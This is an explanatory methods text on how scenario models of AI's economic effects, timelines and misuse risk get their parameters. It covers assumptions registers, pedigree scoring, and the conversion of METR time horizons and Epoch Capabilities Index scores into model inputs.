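# Calibrating scenario models of AI with benchmarks, proxies and judgement

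## What scenario models of AI are and where their numbers come from

A scenario model of AI is a set of equations that turns stated assumptions about AI into a future path for an outcome such as national income, unemployment, AI capability itself or yearly damage from cyberattacks. The assumptions may concern how capable AI systems become, how widely people use them, how much time they save or how often attackers misuse them. Some of these models attach probabilities to their results.

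*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), for example, estimates how much AI raises productivity across the US economy. To a first approximation, it multiplies four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of tasks that AI affects, the share of occasions on which people use AI for those tasks, and the gain each time they do. In one of its scenarios for 2030, the product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 0.032, which puts productivity roughly 3 percent above its level without AI.

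Each of the four numbers is a parameter, which somebody must set before the model can run. Multiplying them is a structural assumption, a choice about the form of the equations. So is letting AI affect only cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and leaving out rapid advances in robotics. Raising the 0.40 to 0.50 raises the answer by a quarter, but no values of the four parameters could produce a boom driven by robots.

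A path also needs an anchor, which is a dated reading at which the path starts or through which it must pass. In this model, the share of tasks that AI affects follows an S-shaped curve that must pass through a reading for mid-2026. That reading, the chosen ceiling and the chosen value for 2030 together determine how steep the curve is.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes what would happen under a given condition, such as what would happen to wages if AI affected 30 percent of tasks by 2030. A forecast also has to say how likely that condition is. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, also gives none. It contains five written narratives, ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", that contrast different outcomes for six uncertainties. If AI turns out to affect only 20 percent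 of tasks in 2030, that does not make the scenario that assumed 30 percent wrong, and only its link from tasks to wages can still be tested.

The AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), produces probabilities by Monte Carlo simulation. The model is run many times with parameters drawn at random from stated ranges, and the probability of a result is how often it occurs. The model's output is separate from its authors' own forecasts. In December 2025, one author's forecast moved the model's median date from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out.

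### Three models, their inputs and their outputs

The model of Korinek and colleagues, which The Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, treats the economy as a large collection of tasks that either workers or capital can perform. Five inputs describe AI: the share of tasks it affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, the gain per use, the fraction of uses in which it replaces the worker instead of helping, and the number of new human tasks that appear for each one automated. Two more describe how easily displaced workers find other jobs. The model produces monthly paths to 2030 for output, wages, labour's share of income and unemployment under scenarios labelled modest, substantial and extreme. Across these scenarios, projected output in 2030 is 1.6 to 32 percent above a path without AI.

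The AI Futures Model is about AI research itself. It starts from the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks. The modellers extend METR's trend and guess which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They then bend the trend downward if computing power and staff grow more slowly, and upward if AI speeds up the research that improves it. The upward correction depends on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or team's work. Later stages follow the automation of research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and then the pace of improvement once people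 no longer contribute. The model produces dates for a series of milestones and the intervals between them. The modellers have kept revising it through 2026.

SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, models misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a type of attack into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each necessary step succeeds, and the damage from a success. The team first estimates these factors for attackers with little or no AI. Experts then judge how far each factor would rise if an AI reached a given score on a benchmark, giving numbers and ranges through a structured procedure called elicitation. (The paper calls this rise "uplift" too, a wider use of the word.) Because the factors multiply, an AI that doubles both the attempts and the chance of success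 quadruples the expected damage. Monte Carlo simulation turns the experts' ranges into a distribution of yearly harm, which gives the chance that losses exceed some sum. The team has tested the method most on cyberattacks and does not claim that it suits diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers more of the chain than any of these. In the model, investment buys computing power, which automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

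These models differ in structure as well as in numbers. In the economic model of Korinek and colleagues, new ideas raise the productivity of labour but do not improve AI, so the model cannot generate an explosive acceleration of research, whatever values a user enters. The AI Futures Model is mainly about the missing feedback loop, in which AI speeds up research and that research improves AI. If the two models disagree about 2030, comparing their parameters will not settle the disagreement.

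### Two senses of calibration

In this section, calibration mostly means setting a model's parameters so that it agrees with chosen evidence. Forecasters also use the word to mean that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, which is more clearly called probability calibration. A model can be calibrated in the first sense but not the second. Three scenarios can each start from carefully chosen data, but if they have no probabilities attached, there is nothing to compare with how often events happen. A Monte Carlo model can match every data point its authors selected and still give ranges that are far too narrow.

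Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott brought the first sense into macroeconomics in the 1980s, when they began to study business cycles with artificial economies run on a computer. In *The Computational Experiment*, Kydland and Prescott (1994) insist that "calibration is not estimation". To estimate a parameter, a researcher looks for a setting where the signal is strong relative to the noise, writes a probability model and infers the parameter's size from data. Calibration means adjusting an instrument until it gives roughly the right answers to questions whose answers are already known. They compare it to marking a thermometer, which must show 0 in ice water and 100 in boiling water. The degrees in between are filled in using the theory that mercury expands almost linearly. The user can apply the same theory to correct the scale in Denver, where water boils at a lower temperature.

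Calibrating a model like a thermometer requires some known answers and a theory that has proved itself in use. Kydland and Prescott thought growth theory met the second requirement for business cycles, but conceded that it "fails spectacularly" on economic development. They also warned against choosing parameters for the closest fit. If the question is how much of a fact a cause explains, tuning the model so that the cause explains as much as possible assumes the answer. Both requirements are hard to meet for models of AI. The S-shaped curves described above pass through one observed point, in mid-2026, and one assumed point, in 2030.

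Hansen and Heckman (1996), in *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, doubted that small-scale studies had given economists a ready supply of estimates to put into large models. They wanted modellers to report routinely how uncertain each parameter was and how far results depended on the specification. They also thought calibration could show other researchers which estimates were missing. Their doubt applies to AI models too. One parameter in the model of Korinek and colleagues governs how easily the economy substitutes one task for another. Its value was assumed in an earlier paper, based on an estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations rather than between tasks. Other estimates range from below one, where tasks complement each other, to above one, where they replace each other. The dispute over method has cooled since the 1990s. For example, lecture slides by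 Wang (2024), an economist at Washington University in St. Louis, present calibration and estimation as complements.

### Pindyck's objection

Climate economists have long used models that combine climate science and economics to price the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called these models close to useless for policy. William Nordhaus's work implied a price of around $20 a ton or less, and Nicholas Stern's implied more than $200. Pindyck argues that if either had used the other's inputs, his answer would have changed accordingly.

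One of those inputs was the discount rate, which sets how much a future loss counts today. In the simplest framework it equals δ + ηg, where δ is the rate at which society discounts the future simply because it is later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η reflects how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Stern set δ near zero and η at 1, on ethical grounds. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2, to match market data. With growth of 2 percent, Stern's discount rate is 2 percent and Nordhaus's is 5.5 percent, so a $100 loss a century from now counts as about $14 today under Stern's rate and 47 cents under Nordhaus's. Measurement can't settle which rate is right, because part of the disagreement is about ethics. The models still produce a price in dollars, and Pindyck calls the impression of precision this gives illusory.

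Drawing parameter values at random does not solve this problem. In a later article, Pindyck argued that attaching probability distributions to parameters about which one knows little "would buy us nothing". Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) adds that economists do not know the right equations either. It recommends a plain sensitivity analysis instead, measuring how much a model's result changes when its key parameters change.

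The history of the AI Futures Model supports the point about equations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the model's median date for the full automation of coding moved by roughly three to five years between April and December 2025, and that better modelling contributed more to its authors' change of view than new evidence did. Varying the old model's parameters would not necessarily have captured that shift. Pindyck's verdict of near-uselessness is harder to apply in full to AI models, because it concerns models from which governments wanted one reliable number. Pindyck also grants that Nordhaus's early model helped economists see how the main variables were connected. A model that only compares the consequences of different assumptions is easier to defend, provided that readers can see which inputs its authors chose freely.

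### Measured values, proxies and judgement

The numbers in a scenario model come from three kinds of source, and the model by Korinek and colleagues uses all three. One kind is a measured value, which is an estimate of the same quantity that the parameter represents. For example, one parameter is the share of employment in cognitive occupations, which was 62.4 percent in 2025 according to the Current Population Survey, a US household survey.

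A proxy is a measured series that stands in for a quantity nobody has measured. For example, no statistical office records what share of the economy's tasks AI affects. One proxy for this is the share of working time in each occupation spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

A judgement-based parameter has a value that a person or panel chose because no data determine it. One example is how quickly growing occupations advertise the new jobs they need to fill. In the three scenarios, employers post a tenth, a quarter or a half of the shortfall each month, and these figures are explicitly labelled as assumptions.

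Whether a number is a measured value or a proxy depends on what it is used for. Survey data show how often job-seekers moved between cognitive and other occupations in the 2010s, so the rate is a measured value for that decade. If a model applies the same rate to workers displaced by AI in large numbers, it is only a proxy.

Sources also differ in how precisely they fix a parameter. A source supports a value if it fixes the parameter's number, as the employment survey does. It supports only the scale if it fixes no more than the order of magnitude. For example, published ratings of which tasks language models could feasibly do suggest that AI may reach some tens of percent of all work by 2030, but they don't determine whether to use 20 or 50 percent. A source supports only the direction if it shows just whether the parameter is above or below some reference value. For example, Korinek and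 colleagues give reasons to expect that displaced workers will find crossing harder than job-seekers did in the 2010s, such as that many will be searching at once for jobs that do not yet exist. These reasons support a rate below the historical one, but they don't establish how far below.

### Why the evidence is thin

Most of the effects in these models have hardly begun. Korinek and colleagues note that AI has not yet displaced a significant share of workers, so nobody can estimate precisely how fast such workers find new jobs. Their scenarios also stay close together until 2027, so the muted labour-market data of 2026 fit the modest scenario and the first months of the extreme one about equally well. Murray and colleagues likewise report few data on misuse harm directly traceable to AI. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the absence of attacks in recent years at least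 puts an upper limit on the risk.

Measurements of capability, by contrast, are plentiful but go out of date. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that the time horizon at 50 percent success rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, a six-month-old measurement is too low by a factor of four. The office first developed its scenarios in 2023, and for the 2026 edition it rewrote the whole evidence base but kept the main uncertainties much the same.

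Some of the most useful data belong to companies. AI providers' logs record how people use AI at work, and the leading laboratories are best placed to observe how much AI speeds up AI research. Korinek and colleagues could draw on records of Claude use, but Claude is one of several assistants, and the records of its rivals belong to other firms. They compared their measure with surveys of AI use, which show the same concentration in cognitive occupations. This agreement makes it more credible that the measure ranks occupations correctly, but gives much weaker support to the measure's level, which the model uses as its anchor.

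## Recording what each assumption rests on

An assumptions register is a table with one row for every choice in a model. Each row records what the number means, what the cited source found, how far that finding is from what the model needs, and who chose the final figure. Korinek and colleagues publish a shorter version, a list of parameters whose last column is headed "Source or basis". The column shows which works a number is based on, but a reader has to go to the text to learn whether those works contain the number.

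### Writing an entry

The automation share, for example, is the fraction of AI-performed work that AI does alone rather than with a worker. Its values in the three scenarios are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90.

An entry starts with the quantity, including its unit, date and population. Here the unit is a fraction between 0 and 1, the population is all the occasions on which AI performs a task in the US economy, and the model holds the value constant from 2026 to 2030. Recording the dates makes it clear that, in the extreme scenario, AI already works alone on 90 percent of these occasions in mid-2026. This hardly affects the results, because AI performs only 1.4 percent of tasks then, but anyone who compares the model with data from 2026 needs to know it.

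The next entry is the source's finding, in its original terms and before any adjustment. Korinek and colleagues cite the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by how people use it. About half of the use on Claude's chat site looks like automation, where the user delegates a task and the model carries it out. The share is about three quarters for use through the API, the interface that other software uses to call the model.

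The entry next describes how the finding differs from the parameter. The index classifies conversations with Claude, while the model covers all AI and is based on tasks weighted by their share of spending. The biggest difference is in what automation means. The index counts a lawyer asking Claude to summarise a contract as automation because the lawyer has delegated the summary, but in the model automation moves the work from labour to capital. The figures also describe recent use, but the model applies them until 2030.

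The modeller then assigns a class of support and records who chose the final number, when and why. Korinek and colleagues explain 0.50 as chat use today and 0.90 as a world in which agentic use is the norm, with AI carrying out longer jobs by itself. The middle value, 0.75, is the same as the API figure.

Structural assumptions need rows too. *Energy security and net zero modelling*, a set of templates from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), allows an assumption to be a number or a method, such as a way of extrapolating a series. The department's *Quality Assurance Guidance for models* (2025) adds that modellers should log implicit assumptions, for example that people make rational economic decisions. Holding the automation share constant is an assumption of this kind.

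### Five classes of support

The classes combine two distinctions from the previous section. One is whether an assumption rests on a measured value, a proxy or judgement, and the other is whether that basis supports a value, a scale or a direction.

- Value measured on the quantity itself: the source estimates the same quantity, for the same population and date, and the model uses the estimate unchanged except for rounding or arithmetic that a reader can repeat.
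- Value measured on a proxy: the source estimates a different quantity, or the same one in another population, period or setting, and the model takes over its number, either directly or through a stated conversion.
- Scale only: the evidence fixes the order of magnitude, and the modeller picks a figure within it.
- Direction or bound only: the evidence places the parameter above or below some reference value, without showing how far.
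- Judgement alone: no evidence narrows the choice further than the definition does. (That a share can't exceed 1 doesn't count as evidence.)

Scenario values in the same row can fall into different classes. Where a number depends on several steps, the weakest step decides.

Calculating a value from data does not by itself weaken the support for it. Korinek and colleagues calculate how often workers quit from two figures in the Current Population Survey. In an average month, 21.9 percent of unemployed people found a job, and 3.84 percent of the labour force was unemployed. If hires equal quits, as they do when unemployment is steady, quits come to 0.219 × 3.84 / 96.16, or 0.875 percent of employment a month. That is 0.105 a year, which they round to 0.11. A reader who accepts that hires equal quits can check the rest of the calculation.

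The elasticity of capital supply governs how readily the economy adds capital when returns rise. The model uses 3, half the long-run figure from an earlier paper. Korinek and colleagues explain that this is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, and that they chose a high value because firms can build computing capacity within a year or two. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show why the factor should be one half. The earlier paper therefore supports the parameter's rough size, but the modellers chose the exact value.

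### What existing schemes record and score

AI modelling has no settled standard for recording what each assumption rests on, a problem other fields have had longer to work on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists how to integrate evidence among the field's open questions.

British government analysts follow the Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), which replaced the 2015 edition. Its assumptions log describes each assumption, quantifies its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. The names matter most for judgement-based parameters, where the person's reasoning is the only support. According to *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments* (Kloprogge, Van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2011), modellers' assumptions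 involve subjective judgement and may carry the modellers' values into the result, which is another reason to record who made and approved them. The paper's method identifies the important assumptions and reviews them for this.

The Government Analysis Function accepts proxies, which it calls surrogate data, when no directly relevant data exist. It warns that they add uncertainty, and asks analysts to explore the effect of using them and to record the decision. It also suggests giving data a "sunset date", after which somebody must refresh or review them. For measurements of AI capability, that date may be only months away.

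Templates turn these fields into ratings. Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide* gives each assumption a red, amber or green mark for quality, a low, medium or high score for sensitivity, another for risk, and a date for its next review. A colour is quick to read, but it can't show whether an amber assumption rests on a good measurement of the wrong quantity or a poor measurement of the right one.

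The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz devised NUSAP, which separates these two problems. The name stands for five qualifiers that accompany a quantity: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) describes them in its guidance on uncertainty. For the share of tasks that AI affects in mid-2026, the numeral is 0.14 and the unit is a share of US tasks at that date. The spread is a range around 0.14. The assessment is a verbal judgement of reliability, such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic". Korinek and colleagues supply one when they call their figure conservative.

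The pedigree describes how the number was produced. Experts score the pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria, and each criterion has a written description for every score. PBL reproduces a matrix for emissions data that uses four criteria.

| Score | Proxy representation | Empirical basis | Methodological rigour | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the desired quantity | Controlled experiments, large direct samples | Best practice in an established discipline | Independent measurements of the same variable over a long domain |
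| 3 | Good fit or measure | Field data, small direct samples | Reliable common method, or best practice in an immature discipline | Independent measurements of a closely related variable over a shorter period |
| 2 | Well correlated, but a different thing | Modelled or indirect data | Acceptable method, limited consensus on reliability | Proxy variable, measurements not independent |
| 1 | Weak correlation | Educated guesses, rules of thumb | Preliminary method, reliability unknown | Weak and very indirect |
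| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

The 0.14 might plausibly score 2 for proxy representation, since Claude use correlates with AI use generally but is not the same. It might score 3 for empirical basis, 2 for method and 2 for validation. The total is 9 out of a maximum of 16, which gives a strength of 0.56.

PBL plots this strength against the parameter's contribution to the spread in the model's output. Better evidence would help most for weakly supported parameters that have a large effect on the output, while those with little effect need little attention. *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model-Based Environmental Assessment* (Van der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) reports four case studies of varying complexity and concludes that NUSAP works for complex models as well as simple calculations, and for assumptions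 as well as parameters.

But the total can hide a weak proxy. An excellent survey of something only weakly related to the parameter would score 1 for proxy representation and 4 on each of the other three criteria, for a strength of 13/16, or 0.81, well above the 0.56 for Claude use. This is a serious flaw for a scenario model of AI, because some of the best data in the field measure the wrong thing. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are proxies for a hazard and do not measure harm in the world, and that a benchmark score probably reflects several capabilities at once. A register that uses pedigree should therefore keep the four scores separate, or at least show the proxy representation score beside the total.

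Panels that write clinical guidelines in medicine handle this problem with GRADE, a scheme for rating their certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They can lower the rating for indirectness, which means that the studies differ from the panel's question in their patients, treatment, comparison or measured outcome. Even a flawless trial showing that a drug lowers blood pressure is only indirect evidence that it prevents strokes.

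The same four comparisons help in writing the gap field of a register. Suppose a modeller needs the gain per use across all cognitive work in 2030, and the evidence is a trial in which an AI assistant sped up customer-service staff. The trial can differ from what the modeller needs in all four respects without being flawed. The workers and the AI are different. The trial may have compared the assistant with no AI at all, while by 2030 the alternative could be an older assistant. The trial also measured speed on a task, whereas the modeller needs the value of what people produce.

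### How far scorers agree

People who score the same assumption often disagree, so PBL presents pedigree scores in a way that shows the disagreement. In one of its examples, six experts scored a parameter for the depletion of natural gas in TIMER, an energy model. PBL draws such results as a kite-shaped diagram with one axis for each criterion. The lowest scores bound a green area, the highest bound an amber one, and the width of the amber band shows how much the experts disagree. This avoids averaging the experts' scores, which is controversial. In some cases, however, a single low score shrank the green area considerably, so PBL adds a lighter shade to show how the area would look without the outlier.

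Written criteria help raters agree. In medicine, Reem Mustafa and colleagues reported in 2013 that people agreed much more closely when they rated evidence by GRADE's criteria than when they gave an overall impression. Modellers might not agree as closely about AI, where the evidence is newer and raters have less practice.

The five classes also leave room for disagreement. The model of Korinek and colleagues assumes that people use AI on 10 percent of the relevant occasions in mid-2026, a figure the modellers set by lowering survey results on the share of firms that use AI. Some people might class this figure as a value measured on a proxy, since it starts from a survey, and others as a bound, since the survey shows only that the true share is lower than the share of firms. It is a bound by the definitions above, because no stated conversion leads from the survey results to 10 percent. Classing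 it as a value measured on a proxy is an easy mistake, and it makes the figure look better supported than it is.

Two people should classify the important rows separately, then compare their answers. The Government Analysis Function requires the person who checks an analysis to be independent of the analyst. If the two still disagree after discussion, the register can keep both classes and the reason for the disagreement.

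### Eight assumptions from one model

The table below classifies eight assumptions from the model of Korinek and colleagues. The evidence column gives the findings they report. Diffusion is the share of relevant occasions on which people use AI. The reinstatement ratio is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task automated. The posting speed is the fraction of missing jobs in growing occupations that employers advertise each month.

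| Assumption | Modest / substantial / extreme | Evidence | Class of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive share of employment | 0.624 in all three | 62.4 percent in the 2025 Current Population Survey | Value, quantity itself |
| Affected tasks, mid-2026 | 0.14 in all three | Share of working time on tasks with significant Claude use | Value, proxy |
| Affected tasks, 2030 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 | Ratings of which tasks language models could do | Scale only |
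| Diffusion, mid-2026 | 0.10 in all three | 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent weighted by employment | Bound only |
| Diffusion, 2030 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.6 | Rapid recent uptake of language models, slow spread of earlier technologies | Direction only |
| Automation share | 0.50 / 0.75 / 0.90 | About half of Claude chat use and three quarters of API use | Value, proxy, for 0.50 and 0.75; direction only for 0.90 |
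| Reinstatement ratio | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0 | About 1 in 1947–87 and about 0.5 in 1987–2017 | Value, proxy, for 0.50; judgement alone for 0.25 and 0 |
| Posting speed | 0.10 / 0.25 / 0.50 | None | Judgement alone |

Even the best-supported row needs a qualification, because the model also uses 0.624 as the ceiling on the share of tasks that AI can ever affect. This assumes that AI could eventually affect every task in cognitive occupations and none in other occupations, though Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that many occupations involve some cognitive work. As a ceiling, the number is a proxy and should have its own row.

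The reinstatement ratio shows why the source's finding should have its own field. The parameter list's entry for this row lists only an estimate of 0.5, but the text covers two periods. In the earlier one, 1947–87, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation, for a ratio of about 1. All three scenarios lie at or below the lower of the two historical figures. The fall between the periods may be a reason to go lower still, but two periods are weak evidence of a trend. To include a return to the conditions of 1947–87, a modeller would need a fourth value.

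The posting speed, which is how fast growing occupations advertise jobs, is highest in the extreme scenario. This holds unemployment down in the scenario where AI displaces the most workers. There may be a good reason for this choice, such as employers responding to a larger shortage, and the register is the place to record it.

Both 2026 anchors draw on data, though one is a proxy and the other only a bound. They put AI's share of all task performances at 0.14 × 0.10, or 1.4 percent, in every scenario. By 2030 that share is 4, 12 or 30 percent, depending on the scenario. The gain per use widens the gap further, since in 2030 it is 0.30, 0.45 or 0.80 in the model's logarithmic units. The combined effect is therefore 0.012, 0.054 or 0.24, which is twenty times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one.

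None of that difference comes from measurement, because it concerns 2030. Eight rows in the full parameter list vary between the scenarios, and Korinek and colleagues label all eight as scenario assumptions. One of them is the gain per use, which is an assumption even for mid-2026, when it already ranges from 0.30 to 0.45. The many labour-market statistics in the same table make the model's starting point realistic, but they can't help a reader choose between the scenarios.

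The evidence for the assumptions also tends to weaken from the modest scenario to the extreme one. The modest scenario uses the automation share of present-day chat and the reinstatement ratio of recent decades. Its search discount, which sets how easily displaced workers move between occupations, comes from survey data for 2010–19. The extreme scenario uses an automation share of 0.90, a reinstatement ratio of 0 and a much lower search discount. The modest scenario's numbers have better sources because they describe the past and present. This does not make the scenario more likely, since the scenarios exist to explore whether 2030 will resemble the past and present.

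### Citations that do not contain the number

Modellers often cite a work beside a parameter when it only covers the same subject and isn't the source of the number. A modeller reads a survey, picks a figure that seems compatible with it, and lists the survey as the source. Someone else then copies the figure and the citation into a new model, where the first modeller's personal judgement looks like an official statistic, although nobody has written anything false.

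The parameter list of Korinek and colleagues cites a Census Bureau survey of firms beside the diffusion anchor of 0.10, so someone who copied only that row could easily credit the Bureau with an estimate it never made. In their text, they give the survey's actual figures, including the 18 and 32 percent above, and explain that they chose a lower number because firms that adopt AI use it for few of their tasks.

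Another row cites three works for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the model sets at 0.5. Two are the earlier paper and the occupational estimate already mentioned, and the third assumed a lower value. All three support the row's description of tasks as complements, but that only means the elasticity is below 1. A reader could easily mistake the three citations for three estimates of 0.5.

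To catch such cases, somebody has to open the original source and look for the number. DESNZ's checklist includes checking input data against the primary reference, though mainly to find errors in copying and conversion. The same check will reveal a number that was never in the source. The checker copies the sentence or table cell containing the figure into the register, with its page and unit. If the model's number differs from the source's, the checker writes out the calculation that connects them.

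When no such calculation exists, the entry can keep its citation but needs a different class. A correct entry for the diffusion anchor would give the survey's 18 and 32 percent as the finding, "bound only" as the class, and Korinek and colleagues as the people who chose 0.10. A later modeller who prefers 0.05 or 0.15 can see that the survey rules out neither.

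## Turning benchmark results into model parameters

Benchmarks measure success on a test, while a scenario model needs a date, a growth rate or a gain in productivity. Getting from the test to the parameter takes five steps. First, an AI gets a score on the test. Second, a statistical model converts scores into a position on a capability scale. Third, the modeller fits a curve through the positions of successive AIs to get a trend. Fourth, the modeller chooses the point on the scale at which a real-world event happens, such as a company no longer needing human programmers. Fifth, the modeller decides how much that event changes the rest of the model.

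Each link needs its own row in the assumptions register. In the AI Futures Model, the rows would look like this:

| Link | In the AI Futures Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Success or failure on each of 228 tasks, mostly in software | Measured |
| Capability scale | Length of task that an AI completes 80 percent of the time | Estimated from scores, with experts setting some task lengths |
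| Trend | Time in which that length doubles | Past pace estimated, future pace assumed |
| Threshold | Length at which an AI counts as an Automated Coder | Judged |
| Effect | How much AI speeds up coding and research | Mostly judged, with a few direct measurements |

Since the weakest step decides the class of support, the model's date for the Automated Coder rests on judgement, however good the scores are.

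### The time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI capability in units of human effort. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. For 29 percent of tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The AI usually makes six independent attempts at each task, and a program scores the results.

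METR then fits a logistic curve for each AI. The logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. A higher α means a more capable AI, and a higher β means that the chance of success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. When p is 50 percent, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is the length at which log₂ t equals α/β.

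METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50 percent horizon of about 137 minutes, and log₂ 137 is 7.1. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.6. Then α is 0.6 × 7.1, or 4.26. For a 30-minute task, log₂ t is 4.91 and the log-odds of success, α − β log₂ t, are 1.31. This means odds of 3.7 to 1, or a 79 percent chance of success. For an 8-hour task the chance is 25 percent. At 80 percent success the odds are 4 to 1, and solving for t gives a horizon of 28 minutes.

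The 80 percent horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. If horizons double every four months, a modeller who requires 80 percent reliability will predict that AI reaches any given task length about nine months later than a modeller who accepts 50 percent would.

At its 50 percent horizon, an AI can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having even odds on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent. This consistency matters for a productivity parameter because a worker who learns which tasks the AI handles can delegate those and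 keep the others, whereas even odds on every task would force them to check everything.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. The human times come from people new to the task, so METR suggests reading a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in 2 hours. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker, so these times can make tasks look longer than they would be for that person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes an opposite bias, which is that counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are.

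### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gave up the human unit in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that it could combine many tests. It fits the index to scores on 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 AI models. It first rescales each score so that random guessing counts as 0 and the best possible result as 1. MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has a guessing rate of 25 percent and faults in about 6.5 percent of its questions, so its scale would run from 25 to about 93.5 percent. GPT-4's score of 86.4 percent would become (86.4 − 25) / (93.5 − 25), or 0.90.

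The next step uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) writes out the formula for a similar index of mathematics:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic function, θ is the AI's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak candidates from strong ones. The ECI replaces questions with whole benchmarks. It can compare two AIs that never took the same test, as long as other AIs' results link the tests they did take. Finally, it rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

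One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Zero has no meaning on this scale, so an AI at 165 is not 10 percent more capable than one at 150. Each additional point adds a fixed amount to the log odds of success on a given benchmark, and the amount differs between benchmarks. On a benchmark where 20 points take an AI from 20 to 80 percent, one more point takes it from 50 to about 53.5 percent, but from 95 to only 95.6 percent. An Epoch AI data insight of September 2026 estimated that the frontier had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to roughly 26 days of frontier progress.

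Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics alone but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A modeller interested in automating coding would therefore pick a different leader from one interested in science. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and gave Astra's earlier high as 169, three points above Lee's figure. An entry in the register should therefore record the date of the index reading as well as the value.

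Epoch AI calculates the ECI from each AI's best result across settings such as thinking effort, so the index describes the upper end of capability rather than what a typical user gets. METR's time horizons are among the index's 59 inputs, so the ECI and the time horizon are not fully independent evidence of rapid progress.

Combining benchmarks also can't remove faults that many of them share. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 popular benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead decision-makers. One is that developers may train on the test questions. All 26 benchmarks carried significant risk on at least one of five dimensions. The paper's severity ratings are expert estimates, so they are better for finding weak spots than for correcting a score.

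### Measurement at the top of the scale

Locating the crossing point of a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and the strongest AIs no longer fail enough tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in METR's suite took people longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

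A single task can change an estimate a lot in this range. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours, the figure he recalled, to about 8 or 20. METR now marks every estimate above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single human attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can set aside a month for it, either.

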